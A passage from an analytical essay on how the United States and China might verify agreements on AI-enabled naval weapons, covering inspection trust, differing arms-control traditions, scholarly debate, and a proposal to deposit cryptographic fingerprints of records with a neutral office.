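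The first belief has some logic, because a country with better satellites and more analysts can learn more from the same access by combining a few details from an inspection with what it already knows. American officials might feel the same way about Chinese inspectors if the balance of forces changed. The United States has also been sceptical on technical grounds. Altmann quotes its National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

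Nuclear inspectors are supposed to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design, so they use machines that process the secret measurements and display only yes or no. A team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, quoted in The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), objected that these machines are so complex that both sides have to trust each other not to have hidden a back door in them. The same objection would apply to a recorder on a boat. Publishing fingerprints addresses part of it, because the owner can calculate them on its own equipment and see every character that the equipment sends.

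Beijing does accept some international inspection. China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, and supports adding verification to the treaty on biological weapons. Both treaties have many members. On nuclear forces, the same white paper calls for voluntary transparency, mainly about intentions and policies. According to CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), China has long favoured broad declarations and rules of behaviour, while the United States has favoured numerical limits and detailed checks. An unverified declaration of control mode would therefore suit Chinese habits better than American ones, and Washington would probably be the first to ask for proof. If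 it did, Beijing would be more likely to accept an international office that held fingerprints from a dozen navies than a bilateral scheme with American inspectors.

Two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing disagree about whether cooperation on AI requires trust first. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, argues that rebuilding basic mutual trust is "the only viable path forward" for American and Chinese measures on military AI. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that building trust before cooperating is the wrong order. Dong writes that Cold War arms control did not wait for trust, and that AI systems can now produce tamper-evident records and prove facts to outsiders without revealing their inner workings. Dong was writing about the most capable commercial AI models. Navies might be less willing to apply the argument to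 weapons, though the cryptography would be the same.

The engineering literature does not resolve the disagreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. It also notes that law and sovereignty may become obstacles before technology does. According to War on the Rocks, verification cannot create an interest in restraint where there is none.

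Much can be done without verifying declarations. Radar is enough to check compliance with the rules about distance and conduct, and Shugart recommends that the United States begin by applying them to its own craft. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes a crisis mechanism for emergencies involving uncrewed equipment, perhaps modelled on international air accident investigations. The country where the aircraft came down normally leads those investigations, and the countries that registered, operated and built it can take part. Over the high seas, the country of registration leads. Under that rule, the owner of the invented boat would lead the investigation, so two navies would need a different rule. Jiang concedes that his proposals as a whole, which mostly concern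 nuclear weapons, fall far short of verifiable assurances, but he thinks doing nothing would be worse.

A navy could even start on its own, sending fingerprints of its records to a neutral office every day without asking for anything in return or promising to release the records. Its rival would have no reason to object, since the fingerprints would place no burden on it and reveal nothing. After an incident, the navy could choose to release the records for the relevant minutes. If it refused, people would suspect it was hiding something, so a navy that expected to lie would be unlikely to start sending fingerprints.
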